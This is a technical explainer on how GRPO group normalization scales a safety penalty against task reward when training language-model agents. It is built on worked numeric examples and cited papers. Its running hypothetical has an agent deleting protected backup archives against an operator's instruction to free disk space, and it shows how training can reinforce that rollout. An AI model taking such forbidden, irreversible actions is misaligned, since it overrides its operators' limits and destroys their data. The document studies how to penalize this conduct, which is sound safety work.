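# Scaling safety penalties against task reward in GRPO training of language-model agents

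## What is traded off when an agent is trained on task reward and a safety penalty?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands or edits files, reads the results, and chooses its next step until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score measures only task success, an agent that does damage while completing the task scores as well as one that completes it carefully. A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the agent breaks a safety rule.

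The developer has to decide how much task success one safety violation should cancel, and usually expresses this as a single number, the penalty weight. If the weight is small, breaking a rule still raises the agent's score whenever it helps with the task. If it is very large, doing nothing may be the safest way to a decent score, since an idle agent breaks no rules. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then processes the score further before using it for training, which changes the force of the penalty from task to task. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO the dominant approach among methods that fine-tune language models without a separate value-predicting network.

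### One agent, eight attempts

Suppose an operator tells an agent with command-line access to free 20 GB on a server without touching the backups folder. The agent can clear caches, compress logs, or uninstall packages. It can also violate the instruction by deleting a few old backup archives, which are large and easy to find.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, with all its tool calls. After each rollout a checker records two things. The task reward R is 1 if 20 GB are free and 0 otherwise. The cost C is 1 if anything in the backups folder has changed or vanished, and 0 if the folder is intact. C stays at 1 whether the agent deleted one archive or forty. The combined score is

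S = R − λC

where λ, the penalty weight, is the number that multiplies the cost. Four outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | R | C | S at λ = 0.5 | S at λ = 1 | S at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frees the space, backups intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frees the space, deletes backups | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails, backups intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails, deletes backups | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

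The ranking of the middle two rows depends on λ. A destructive success scores higher than a harmless failure when λ is below 1, lower when λ is above 1, and the same when λ is exactly 1.

Setting λ above 1 removes the incentive to violate a rule only for an agent that knows for certain that its plan will break it. If p is the success rate on a prompt and q is the violation rate, the average score is p − λq. The subtracted penalty therefore doesn't rule out violations, because a large enough gain in p can outweigh it. For example, a hasty clean-up script that raises p by 50 percentage points and q by 5 still increases the average score at λ = 2, and continues to do so until λ reaches 10.

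### From a score to a training update

For each sampled rollout, policy-gradient methods compute the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. They multiply each direction by a signed number, called the *advantage*, and add up the results. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size determines how strong the effect is. A developer's intended trade-off between success and safety therefore affects the model only through the advantages.

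The oldest method of this family, REINFORCE, uses the raw score as the multiplier, which is correct on average but noisy. If all rollouts on a task scored between 9 and 10, every one of them would get a strong push upward, and the differences between their scores would be small compared with the sampling noise. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, ideally the score the model could expect from that point. This lowers the noise without shifting the average update. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) goes through the proof that the average stays the same, which holds because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1, so an equal push on all of them cancels out.

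Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for training language models on human preferences, gets the baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the final score from any point in an unfinished text. This takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once in the usual PPO pipeline: the one being trained, a frozen reference copy, a reward model and the value model.

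Shao, Wang and colleagues proposed GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to get rid of the value model. They gave two reasons. The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, so it adds heavily to the memory and computing bill. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) while the value model has to make accurate predictions at every token before that. GRPO replaces the prediction with a comparison. For each prompt it samples a *group* of G rollouts, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline:

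A_i = (S_i − mean S) / std S

Here S_i is the score of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the G rollouts on the same prompt. If an agent attempts the disk-space task eight times, each attempt is compared only with the other seven, not with attempts at an easier task.

Suppose we first score a group of eight rollouts without the penalty, so that S = R. Two rollouts succeed. One clears package caches and old logs, and the other deletes three archives from the backups folder. The remaining six free too little space and leave the backups alone.

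- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
- Each success lies 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation σ_R, is 0.433. (For a reward that is always 0 or 1 there is a shortcut: σ_R = √(p(1 − p)).)
- Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

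The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do. The rollout that destroyed the archives and the clean one both get +1.73, so reward alone reinforces them equally. Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the harmless command that looked up the free space in the destructive rollout also gets +1.73. When a penalty lowers that rollout's advantage, it lowers the advantage of this command by the same amount. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, which did better than whole-answer scoring on the two mathematics benchmarks in that comparison. The disk-space agent's 0/1 reward and cost apply to complete rollouts.

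The argument for baselines justifies the subtraction in the formula but doesn't address the division, which removes the scale of the scores. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the advantages don't change. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of an open-source training library, warns that without the division, the size of each update depends directly on the raw reward scale and the composition of the batch. Removing the scale is convenient when there is one reward, but less benign when the score is a sum, because the divisor then depends on both the task reward and the safety penalty.

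GRPO was first used with a single reward, to train on mathematics problems. The training also included a penalty for drifting away from the reference model (the KL penalty). PPO pipelines commonly subtract this penalty from the reward, but *DeepSeekMath* keeps it outside the advantage, as a separate term of the training objective with a coefficient of 0.04, so it is never divided by the group's standard deviation. A safety penalty inside S is divided by that standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes adding all the rewards together and applying GRPO to the sum as the common way to train on several objectives, and Hugging Face's implementation does this by default.

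### Two units for the exchange rate

The *exchange rate* is the number of task successes that one violation offsets in the training update. If a success adds 1 to the combined score, the exchange rate before any normalization is λ, so at λ = 0.5 two violations cancel one success. Suppose a change in the agent's behavior raises the success rate on the disk-space task from 25% to 35% and the violation rate from 12.5% to 32.5%. The average combined score stays at 0.1875, so by this measure the agent is no better or worse.

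This is an exchange rate *per event*, one violation against one success. People have this unit in mind when they say that deleting a backup is "twice as bad" as failing the task. The rate depends on how the developer scaled the reward. In one task that Liu and colleagues study, the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1. With equal weights, getting the format right is worth one sixth of the distance between the worst tool call and a perfect one. The same penalty weight therefore sets a different exchange rate in a project with a different reward range.

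The other unit is *per standard deviation*. Some methods standardize reward and cost separately within the group, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before applying the weight. A weight of 1 then means that one typical deviation in cost offsets one typical deviation in reward. Rescaling the reward no longer matters, but the size of a typical deviation in violations depends on how often they occur in the group.

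The group of eight shows how far apart the units can lie. Two rollouts of eight succeed, so σ_R = 0.433. One of eight violates, so the standard deviation of the cost is σ_C = √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. In standardized terms, the step from failure to success is 1 / 0.433 = 2.31 units long, and the step from no violation to violation is 1 / 0.331 = 3.02 units long. With a weight of 1 per standard deviation, one violation therefore offsets 3.02 / 2.31 = 1.31 successes. The general conversion is

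per-event rate = per-standard-deviation weight × σ_R / σ_C

and it works in the other direction too: a per-event rate of 1 in this group amounts to 0.76 per standard deviation. The two units agree only where reward and cost happen to have the same spread, which for 0/1 outcomes means p = q or p = 1 − q.

Published work often uses the same symbol for a weight on raw rewards and a weight on standardized rewards, which makes the two easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues use w for both. Girgis and colleagues use one λ while comparing weighting before standardization with weighting after it. They also put a weight λ_R on the task reward, so in their notation the per-event rate is the cost's weight divided by λ_R. A statement such as "we set the safety weight to 0.5" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the weight is applied before or after standardization. Hugging Face's trainer, with its default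 settings, applies the weight to the raw rewards before standardization, so it is a per-event weight.

### A fixed weight or a limit

So far the developer has chosen λ without directly controlling the violation rate. Girgis and colleagues describe this as common practice in the fine-tuning of large models, where people set the weights by hand and keep them fixed throughout training. Alternatively, the developer can set a limit on violations, say that at most 1% of rollouts may touch the backups, and training raises or lowers the weight until the agent meets it. A weight adjusted by training is called a *multiplier*, after the Lagrange multipliers of constrained optimization. With a 0/1 cost the limit is simply a percentage of rollouts, which is easier to discuss with the server's owner than "λ = 0.5". In their simplest test, a grid on which a simulated agent must reach a goal without stepping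 on lava or letting its battery run low, Girgis and colleagues set both limits at 0.01. Because a limit applies to an average, an agent can meet a 1% limit overall and still delete backups in half its attempts at some rare kind of task. The question of units also remains, because the multiplier enters the update in the same place as a fixed λ and acts per event or per standard deviation depending on where the code applies it.

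### Numerical conventions

All worked examples use G = 8, the default group size in Hugging Face's trainer. Groups can be much larger; *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

The examples also use the population standard deviation, which divides the summed squared deviations by G. Wang and colleagues write GRPO's formula this way. Others use the sample version, which divides by G − 1. Liu and colleagues, for example, report advantages of ±0.7071 for a group of two rollouts with different scores, where the population version would give ±1. The code of verl, another open-source training library, also uses the sample version, which is the default in PyTorch's standard-deviation function. At G = 8, the sample version makes every advantage about 6.5% smaller, so the +1.73 above becomes +1.62. The conversion between the two units stays the same, because σ_R and σ_C change by the same factor.

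Implementations also add a small constant ε (0.000001 in verl) to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are equal. Every score then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. For all other groups in these examples, ε is negligible because the smallest nonzero standard deviation with eight rollouts and a 0/1 reward is 0.331.

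## How does task difficulty change the force of a penalty?

*Joint normalization* means applying GRPO's formula to the combined score S = R − λC. With σ_S for the standard deviation of S within the group, the advantage of rollout i splits into a reward part and a penalty part:

A_i = (R_i − mean R) / σ_S − λ(C_i − mean C) / σ_S

A success adds 1/σ_S to a rollout's advantage, and a violation subtracts λ/σ_S. Within a group, both are divided by the same σ_S, so the ratio of penalty to reward is always λ. With λ = 0.5, a violation cancels half the gain from a success, however hard the task is.

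*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves more generally that any two rollouts with the same weighted sum of rewards get the same advantage under joint normalization. *BalCapRL* treats this as a weakness, because the update can't distinguish a caption that does well on one reward from a caption that does equally well on another. But a developer who chose λ to fix an exchange rate wants this behavior. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a framework for training planning agents on mobile devices, keeps a shared divisor to preserve the relative weights of the reward components.

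The trouble starts when training adds up the updates from many tasks. If σ_S were the same on all of them, dividing by it would only rescale the learning rate. It varies, however, according to

σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ Cov(R, C)

Cov(R, C) is the covariance of reward and cost. For 0/1 outcomes, it equals the share of rollouts that both succeed and violate, minus p × q, and it is positive when violating rollouts succeed more often than the others. Task difficulty affects σ_S mainly through σ_R = √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed and falls to zero when all or none do. Since the penalty's weight is λ/σ_S, the same λ tends to act more strongly on tasks the agent nearly always or nearly never solves.

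### Three servers, one violation each

Suppose the disk-space agent works on three servers. Each group has eight rollouts, exactly one of which deletes backups, and λ is 0.5.

| | Group A: four succeed, one of them by violating | Group B: all eight succeed, one violates | Group C: only one succeeds, by violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4375 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| σ_S | 0.464 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
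| Advantage of a clean success | +1.21 | +0.38 | (none) |
| Advantage of the violating success | +0.13 | −2.65 | +2.65 |
| Advantage of a failure | −0.94 | (none) | −0.38 |

In group A the scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and four zeros. The violating success, the rollout that deleted backups, scores 0.0625 above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.464 gives it an advantage of +0.13. This is 1.08 below the advantage of a clean success, half the 2.16 gap between a clean success and a failure, as λ = 0.5 requires. The advantage is still positive, so training makes the violating rollout more likely. Its probability rises relative to the failures but falls relative to the clean successes, which training reinforces much more strongly.

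The server in group B has an enormous cache, so all eight attempts free 20 GB, but one needlessly deletes an archive. All the rewards are equal, so σ_R and the covariance are zero and σ_S reduces to λσ_C. The violator's advantage is then −λ(1 − 1/8) / (λσ_C) = −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65. The penalty weight cancels out, so the violator would get −2.65 whether λ was 0.001 or 1,000. The same happens when all eight rollouts fail and one of them violates. On such tasks, cutting λ to a tenth because the rule is minor has no effect. This would fit a result from the gridworld of Girgis and colleagues, where a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum.

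The outcome in group B is defensible because the violation gained nothing, so training it away doesn't reduce task success. But in such a group, GRPO also amplifies any other small term in the score, including a mild preference for shorter answers and the mistakes of an unreliable checker. If the checker wrongly flags one of eight clean successes, that rollout also gets an advantage of −2.65. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* addresses this problem for a bonus that rewards efficient task completion. When all rollouts succeed, only small differences in efficiency remain, and ordinary GRPO would amplify them into full-sized advantages. The framework therefore sets a minimum for the divisor, √(p_high(1 − p_high)), where p_high is the success rate above which training turns to efficiency. With this floor, the size of the advantages depends on the efficiency weight again.

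Group C comes from a server whose disk is full of data the agent may not touch. Seven attempts free too little space, and the only one that reaches 20 GB deletes backups to do so. Reward and cost are therefore both 1 for that attempt and 0 for the other seven, so S = (1 − λ)R. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 − λ and leaves only its sign. The attempt that deletes backups gets an advantage of +2.65 for every λ below 1 and −2.65 for every λ above 1. At exactly 1, all the scores are zero and the group provides no training signal.

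With λ = 0.5, the penalty has no effect in group C, because the violator would also get an advantage of +2.65 without it. That is the highest advantage possible in a group of eight, because the advantages sum to zero and their squares average 1, which caps any one of them at √(G − 1), or √7 here. The agent therefore gets the strongest possible encouragement to delete backups on the task where it has found no safe solution. Raising λ toward 1 does not weaken this encouragement, and raising it above 1 produces the strongest possible discouragement of the only attempt that worked, plus a small push toward the seven failures.

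### The same violation at six levels of difficulty

The next table covers the cases between these groups by varying only the number of successes. In every row, exactly one successful rollout violates, no failed rollout does, and λ is 0.5.

| Successes in eight | λ/σ_S | Violator's advantage without a penalty | Violator's advantage with the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | +2.65 | +2.65 | 0 |
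| 2 | 1.44 | +1.73 | +0.90 | −0.83 |
| 4 | 1.08 | +1.00 | +0.13 | −0.87 |
| 6 | 1.17 | +0.58 | −0.44 | −1.01 |
| 7 | 1.44 | +0.38 | −0.90 | −1.28 |
| 8 | 3.02 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

The last column shows that the penalty has a larger effect on the rollout it targets as the task gets easier. The λ/σ_S column doesn't follow this pattern, because a small σ_S also increases the credit for a success. Its value is as high on the hardest task as on the easiest. With one success in eight, the violating rollout loses 3.02 for the violation but gains 6.05 for the success, which leaves it about 3 above the failures.

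The violator's advantage changes sign between four and five successes. In general, if k of eight rollouts succeed and one of those successes is a violator, the violator's advantage is positive when λ is below (8 − k)/7. That threshold is 1 for a single success, 0.57 for four and 0.29 for six.

Subtracting the group mean determines which rollouts have positive advantages, and dividing by a positive number can't change the sign. A mean-only advantage would therefore also reinforce the violating success in group C. But with λ = 0.5, that advantage would be +0.44, half the +0.88 it would be without a penalty, so the developer's choice of λ would at least have some effect.

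### When breaking the rule helps with the task

Developers usually add a penalty because the forbidden action is a shortcut to task success. Violations and successes then tend to occur in the same rollouts, so Cov(R, C) is positive and the last term of the formula reduces σ_S.

Moving group A's one violation from a successful rollout to a failed one leaves the success rate at 50% and the violation rate at 12.5%, but it changes the covariance from +0.0625 to −0.0625 and raises σ_S from 0.464 to 0.583. A violation then lowers the advantage by 0.86 instead of 1.08, and a success raises it by 1.72 instead of 2.16, so the exchange rate in the group remains 0.5. The difference in covariance alone makes the original group's update about 26% stronger than the modified group's.

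*CorrGRPO* (2026) describes the effect for any sum of rewards. GRPO multiplies a group's centered scores by one coefficient, 1/σ_S. This coefficient shrinks when two rewards rise and fall together, because their sum varies more, and grows when one tends to fall as the other rises, because they partly cancel. A safety penalty enters the sum as −λC, so when a violation helps with the task, the penalty partly cancels the gain in task reward. *CorrGRPO* also points out that a reward on a large scale dominates σ_S. If a developer adds a speed bonus to group A with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the rest of the score, σ_S rises from 0.464 to 1.10. The scaled penalty for a violation then falls from 1.08 to 0.45, even though λ is unchanged.

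In the extreme case, the task reward and the penalty almost cancel. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, give this as one reason for avoiding joint normalization when they train a model to answer questions about images: opposed rewards can push the divisor toward zero, and GRPO then amplifies noise. They credit the point to the *GDPO* paper and don't test it separately. In Group C at λ = 0.99, the violating success scores 0.01, the failures score 0, and σ_S is 0.0033. The success adds about 302 to the violator's advantage and the violation subtracts about 299, which leaves the violator the usual 3.02 above the others. A difference of 0.01 points therefore produces a full-strength update. The cap of 2.65 still limits individual advantages, but a tiny error in the reward or in the choice of λ can decide the direction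 of a large update.

### Effective weights and correlations

Two published theorems seem to contradict the constant exchange rate inside a group. Both measure influence in standard deviations.

Girgis and colleagues rewrite the jointly normalized advantage in terms of standardized reward and cost. Let Z_R and Z_C stand for these standardized values. A rollout's deviation from the mean reward is then σ_R Z_R, its deviation from the mean cost is σ_C Z_C, and after division by σ_S the advantage reads

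A = (σ_R / σ_S) Z_R − (λσ_C / σ_S) Z_C

when the task reward has a weight of 1. They call λσ_C/σ_S the effective multiplier of the cost. In group A it is 0.36, against 1.08 for the reward, a ratio of 0.33 rather than the 0.5 that the developer chose. In group B the cost has an effective weight of exactly 1 and the reward has none. In group C the weights are 1 for the cost and 2 for the reward.

These are weights per standard deviation. Multiplying their ratio by σ_R/σ_C converts it to a rate per event. In group A, this gives 0.33 × 0.5 / 0.33 = 0.5, which is the original λ. Girgis and colleagues regard the gap between λ and the effective multiplier as a distortion of the intended trade-off. This is fair if the developer meant λ as a weight per standard deviation. If the developer meant it as a rate per event, the trade-off is not distorted within the group, and the problem is the differences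 between groups.

The other theorem comes from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, who ask how closely the advantage follows each component of a summed reward. For a component R_i with standard deviation σ_i, and a total with standard deviation σ, they derive the correlation

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X) / (σσ_i)

where X is the sum of the covariances between R_i and the other components. They assume an infinitely large group, though the algebra also works for the eight rollouts of a finite one. If the components are uncorrelated, X is zero and the correlation is σ_i/σ. In one of their illustrations, two random rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. By the formula, the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the wide reward and only 0.20 with the narrow one. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors high-variance rewards and neglects the rest.

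For group A, with the penalty −λC as one component, the formula gives 0.94 for the task reward and −0.05 for the penalty, so the advantages in this group very slightly favor violating. The single violator has an advantage of +0.13, while the other seven average −0.02. A correlation has no units and describes how much of the variation within a group a component accounts for. A rare violation accounts for little of that variation, even if every violation reduces the reward by exactly λ.

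Ichihara and colleagues also derive the correlation for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and get the same result. The results must match because dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number can't change a correlation. High-variance rewards therefore dominate because rewards with unequal spreads are added together, and removing the division doesn't prevent this. The division causes a separate problem by treating tasks unequally.

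### Difficulty bias with a single reward

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this unequal treatment in the simpler case of GRPO with a single reward, and calls it *question-level difficulty bias*. When a question is too easy or too hard, nearly all the rewards in its group are equal, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives that question more weight in the update. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often normalizes advantages, but usually over a whole batch, so all questions share one divisor.

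Their remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops two divisors: the standard deviation and the response length. In their analysis, dividing by length makes the penalty for long wrong answers too small. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions with both methods. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had stopped improving much, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. These results are evidence about the length divisor. The experiment removed both divisors together and mainly reported length, so it doesn't show how much harm the difficulty bias does, and their argument about that bias is based on the formula.

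Bay and Yearick (2026) quantify the bias in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For a 0/1 reward and large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in the success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 for a task the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight would be 1 for every task. With it, training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, which is steepest near 0 and 1, instead of the average success rate.

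Extreme tasks don't necessarily dominate training, even though they get a larger weight per unit of improvement. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from one group equals σ_R times the contrast between its successful and failed rollouts. A lopsided group therefore always moves the model less than an evenly split one with the same contrast. Dividing by σ_R narrows this gap but doesn't close it, since the update would otherwise be σ_R² times the contrast.

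They then estimate the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with known success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With very large groups, problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. With eight rollouts per group, the share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups for these problems are all successes or all failures and contribute nothing to the update. At that size, 44% of all groups on Big-Math are of this kind.

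The bias can also be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, using one adjustable number per prompt in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 99% with GRPO and 88% with the version without the division. A real language model shares its parameters across tasks, so this result may not carry over, but it explains why someone might keep the division when there is only one reward.

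A group whose rollouts all earn the same task reward produces no update from that reward alone. With a safety penalty added, a group in which every rollout succeeds produces an update if some rollouts violate and others don't. The penalty then determines the entire update, at a strength that doesn't depend on λ. On a set of agent tasks as lopsided in difficulty as Big-Math, 44% of the groups would be candidates for such updates.

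### The exchange rate over a whole batch

For a single cost, Girgis and colleagues write the update from one group as a fraction. The numerator is the direction that raises the success rate minus λ times the direction that raises the violation rate, both estimated from the rollouts, and the denominator is σ_S. Each task's contribution to a batch is therefore weighted by its own 1/σ_S, so the batch's exchange rate between success and violations depends on which tasks they occur in.

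Suppose a batch contains one group like A, where half the rollouts succeed, and one like B, where all of them do. The agent could start deleting old archives early in each attempt. This would raise the violation rate by 10 percentage points on both tasks and the success rate on the harder task by x points. The success rate on the easier task can't rise any further. At λ = 0.5, the deletions would increase the total plain score across the two tasks if x is greater than 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10 points.

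Under joint normalization the harder task has a weight of 1 / 0.464 = 2.16 and the easier one 1 / 0.165 = 6.05. The habit now breaks even when

2.16x = 0.5 × (2.16 × 10 + 6.05 × 10)

which gives x = 19. The developer asked for an exchange rate of 0.5 successes per violation and got 0.95. (The calculation holds σ_S fixed. In real training it fluctuates, since each new group on the same task has a different mix of outcomes.)

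The penalty can also be weaker than intended. Suppose the habit produces its successes on a hard task where one clean rollout in eight succeeds, and its violations only on the task of group A. On the hard task, σ_S is 0.331 and the weight is 3.02, so one violation offsets 0.5 × 2.16 / 3.02 = 0.36 successes. Adding easy tasks to the training set makes the penalty stricter overall if the agent sometimes commits violations on them, while adding hard tasks without any violations makes it more lenient.

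The rate also changes during training because GRPO recomputes σ_S from fresh rollouts at every step. A task may begin like group C, where the agent's only success comes from deleting backups and the penalty does nothing. Once the agent finds some clean solutions, the task resembles group A. When every rollout succeeds, it resembles group B, where a lone violator gets −2.65 whatever the penalty weight. That figure would change if more rollouts violated, because σ_C depends on how many do.

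## How does the number of violating samples change the penalty?

On the server with the enormous cache (group B), all eight rollouts succeeded, and the one that deleted an archive got an advantage of −2.65 regardless of the penalty weight. Now suppose several rollouts on that server delete archives. The task rewards are still equal, so the combined scores differ only by the penalty λ, which applies to a share q of the group.

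A violator then scores λ(1 − q) below the group mean, and a safe rollout scores λq above it. The standard deviation is λ√(q(1 − q)). Dividing by it removes λ and leaves

advantage of a violator = −√((1 − q)/q)

advantage of a safe rollout = +√(q/(1 − q))

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives these expressions for wrong and right answers using the model's true success probability. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves them for the share of right answers observed in a finite group, so its version applies to eight rollouts.

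| Violators in eight | Advantage of each violator | Advantage of each safe rollout | Sum over all violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −3.46 |
| 3 | −1.29 | +0.77 | −3.87 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −4.00 |
| 5 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −3.87 |
| 6 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −3.46 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

The penalty a rollout receives for the same deletion is seven times as large when it is the only violator as when six others also violate. The group's total penalty, the sum in the last column, equals 8σ_C, so it is largest when half the rollouts violate. As violations become more common, the advantages that are largest in magnitude shift from the violators to the few safe rollouts. Separate normalization, which standardizes the cost on its own, gives the same numbers for the cost term even when the task rewards differ.

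### When every rollout violates

GRPO compares rollouts only with one another, not with an outside standard, so if all eight delete archives, their scores are equal and every advantage is zero. Raising λ doesn't help, because it lowers all eight scores equally. Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't help either. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that the deviations from the mean are already zero, so multiplying them by any finite number leaves them at zero.

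The result is worse if the task rewards differ. Suppose all eight rollouts delete backups and four of them free enough space. All eight receive the same penalty, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The four that free enough space each get an advantage of +1.00, the same as they would without the rule against deleting backups.

Such groups are common when a habit is ingrained. *Where Groups Split* calculates that about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous when an outcome has a probability of 5%. If the agent leaves the backups alone in only 5% of its attempts, about two thirds of its groups therefore contain no safe rollout to reinforce. With 64 rollouts per group, the figure would be below 4%. But if the agent never leaves the backups alone, no group will contain a safe rollout, whatever its size. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*,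 similarly argue that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, a more sophisticated policy-gradient method won't get training started.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it improved the hardest prompts faster than the other two methods they compared, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. Discarding these groups also means that a prompt never contributes to training if the agent always violates on it and has the same task outcome each time.

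Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, instead start from a failed tool call. They append an error message that describes the fault and sample a new group of attempts from there, which typically gives more varied outcomes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use from 42.75% to 46.75%. Their failures are invalid or incorrect tool calls, which an agent can retry. A deleted archive may be impossible to recover, so for the disk-space agent the new attempts would have to start before the deletion.

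### What training minimizes

The table describes single groups. To see what training minimizes over many groups, it helps to start with the mean-only advantage. In large groups, its average update on this prompt is −λ∇q, where ∇q is the direction in which the model's parameters raise the violation rate fastest. Each percentage point of q therefore counts equally. GRPO also divides by λ√(q(1 − q)), so its average update is

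−∇q / √(q(1 − q))

This is the downhill direction of the function 2 arcsin √q, whose derivative is 1/√(q(1 − q)). Davis and Recht also derive the arcsine curve that GRPO follows with a single 0/1 reward. Counting violations instead of safe rollouts only flips the curve vertically, because 2 arcsin √(1 − q) = π − 2 arcsin √q.

The derivative can be read as the weight that training gives to a small change in the violation rate q. It is 2 at q = 0.5, 3.3 at q = 0.1 and about 10 at q = 0.01. Reducing violations from 50% to 49% lowers the objective by 0.02, while reducing them from 1% to 0% lowers it by 0.20.

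A developer might welcome this, since it keeps pushing the model to avoid violations after they have become rare. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain probability. They argue that with a single question, every increasing function of the success probability reaches its maximum at the same point, and that a sufficiently flexible model could reach the maximum on all questions at once. This argument is weaker for a safety penalty. If caution on one server reduces the agent's successes on another, no model is best at both, and the choice of rescaling affects the compromise.

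Advice about correctness rewards can also be wrong for safety penalties. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) criticizes the same curve for overemphasizing problems that the model already solves, and proposes a weight that stays finite and falls steadily as the success rate rises. If success means following a safety rule, the "already solved" prompts are those where violations are rare, so the proposed weight would be lowest on those prompts.

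### Rare violations in small groups

Applying a penalty of 10 at a 1% violation rate requires groups large enough to measure a rate that low. In a group of eight, the smallest nonzero rate is 12.5%, which is one violating sample.

Bay and Yearick's identity, by which a group's update equals its standard deviation times a contrast between its two kinds of rollout, leads to a price for finite groups. Neither they nor Davis and Recht apply it to a safety cost, so what follows is a derivation from their results. On average, the contrast between safe and violating rollouts is −∇q / (q(1 − q)). Multiplying it by the average standard deviation gives

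price = E[σ_C] / (q(1 − q))

where E[σ_C] is the average of σ_C over all the groups that the agent might produce, including those without a violator, where σ_C is zero. When q is very small, a group contains one violator with a probability of about Gq and almost never contains two. With one violator, σ_C = √(G − 1)/G. The average is therefore about q√(G − 1), and the price approaches √(G − 1) as q approaches zero. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives the same value when the probability in it is set to zero.

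| Violation rate q | Price at G = 8 | Price at G = 16 | Price in very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 2.33 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| 5% | 2.47 | 3.27 | 4.59 |
| 1% | 2.61 | 3.73 | 10.05 |
| Approaching 0 | 2.65 | 3.87 | no limit |

(With the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) uses when it writes out GRPO's advantage, the two ceilings are slightly lower, at 2.47 and 3.75.)

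With eight rollouts per group, the penalty varies by a factor of only 1.4 across the table, so the arcsine curve is a poor description of training at this group size when violations are rare. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69 rollouts per group to come within 5% of the large-group update, and a prompt with a 5% violation rate needs the same number.

The effective penalty is nearly constant across violation rates at G = 8, but the developer doesn't choose its size. With a mean-only advantage, it would be 0.875λ at every violation rate, or 0.44 for λ = 0.5. (The factor is 7/8 because the group mean includes the rollout being compared with it.) Dividing by the standard deviation instead gives the values in the table, which depend on group size but not on λ. At G = 8, they are four to six times as high as 0.44. Increasing G from 8 to 64 raises the effective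 penalty at q = 0.01 from 2.61 to 6.74, so a developer who enlarges the groups to get steadier training also makes the safety penalty stricter.

These penalties are averages over groups that mostly contain no violations. At q = 0.01, a group contains a violator with probability 1 − 0.99^G, which is 7.7% for eight rollouts and 14.9% for sixteen. About 92 of 100 groups of eight supply no information about the rule. Nearly all the others contain exactly one violator, which gets the full −2.65. If the violation rate falls to 0.1%, only 8 groups in 1,000 contain a violator, and raising λ can't make up for the missing samples.

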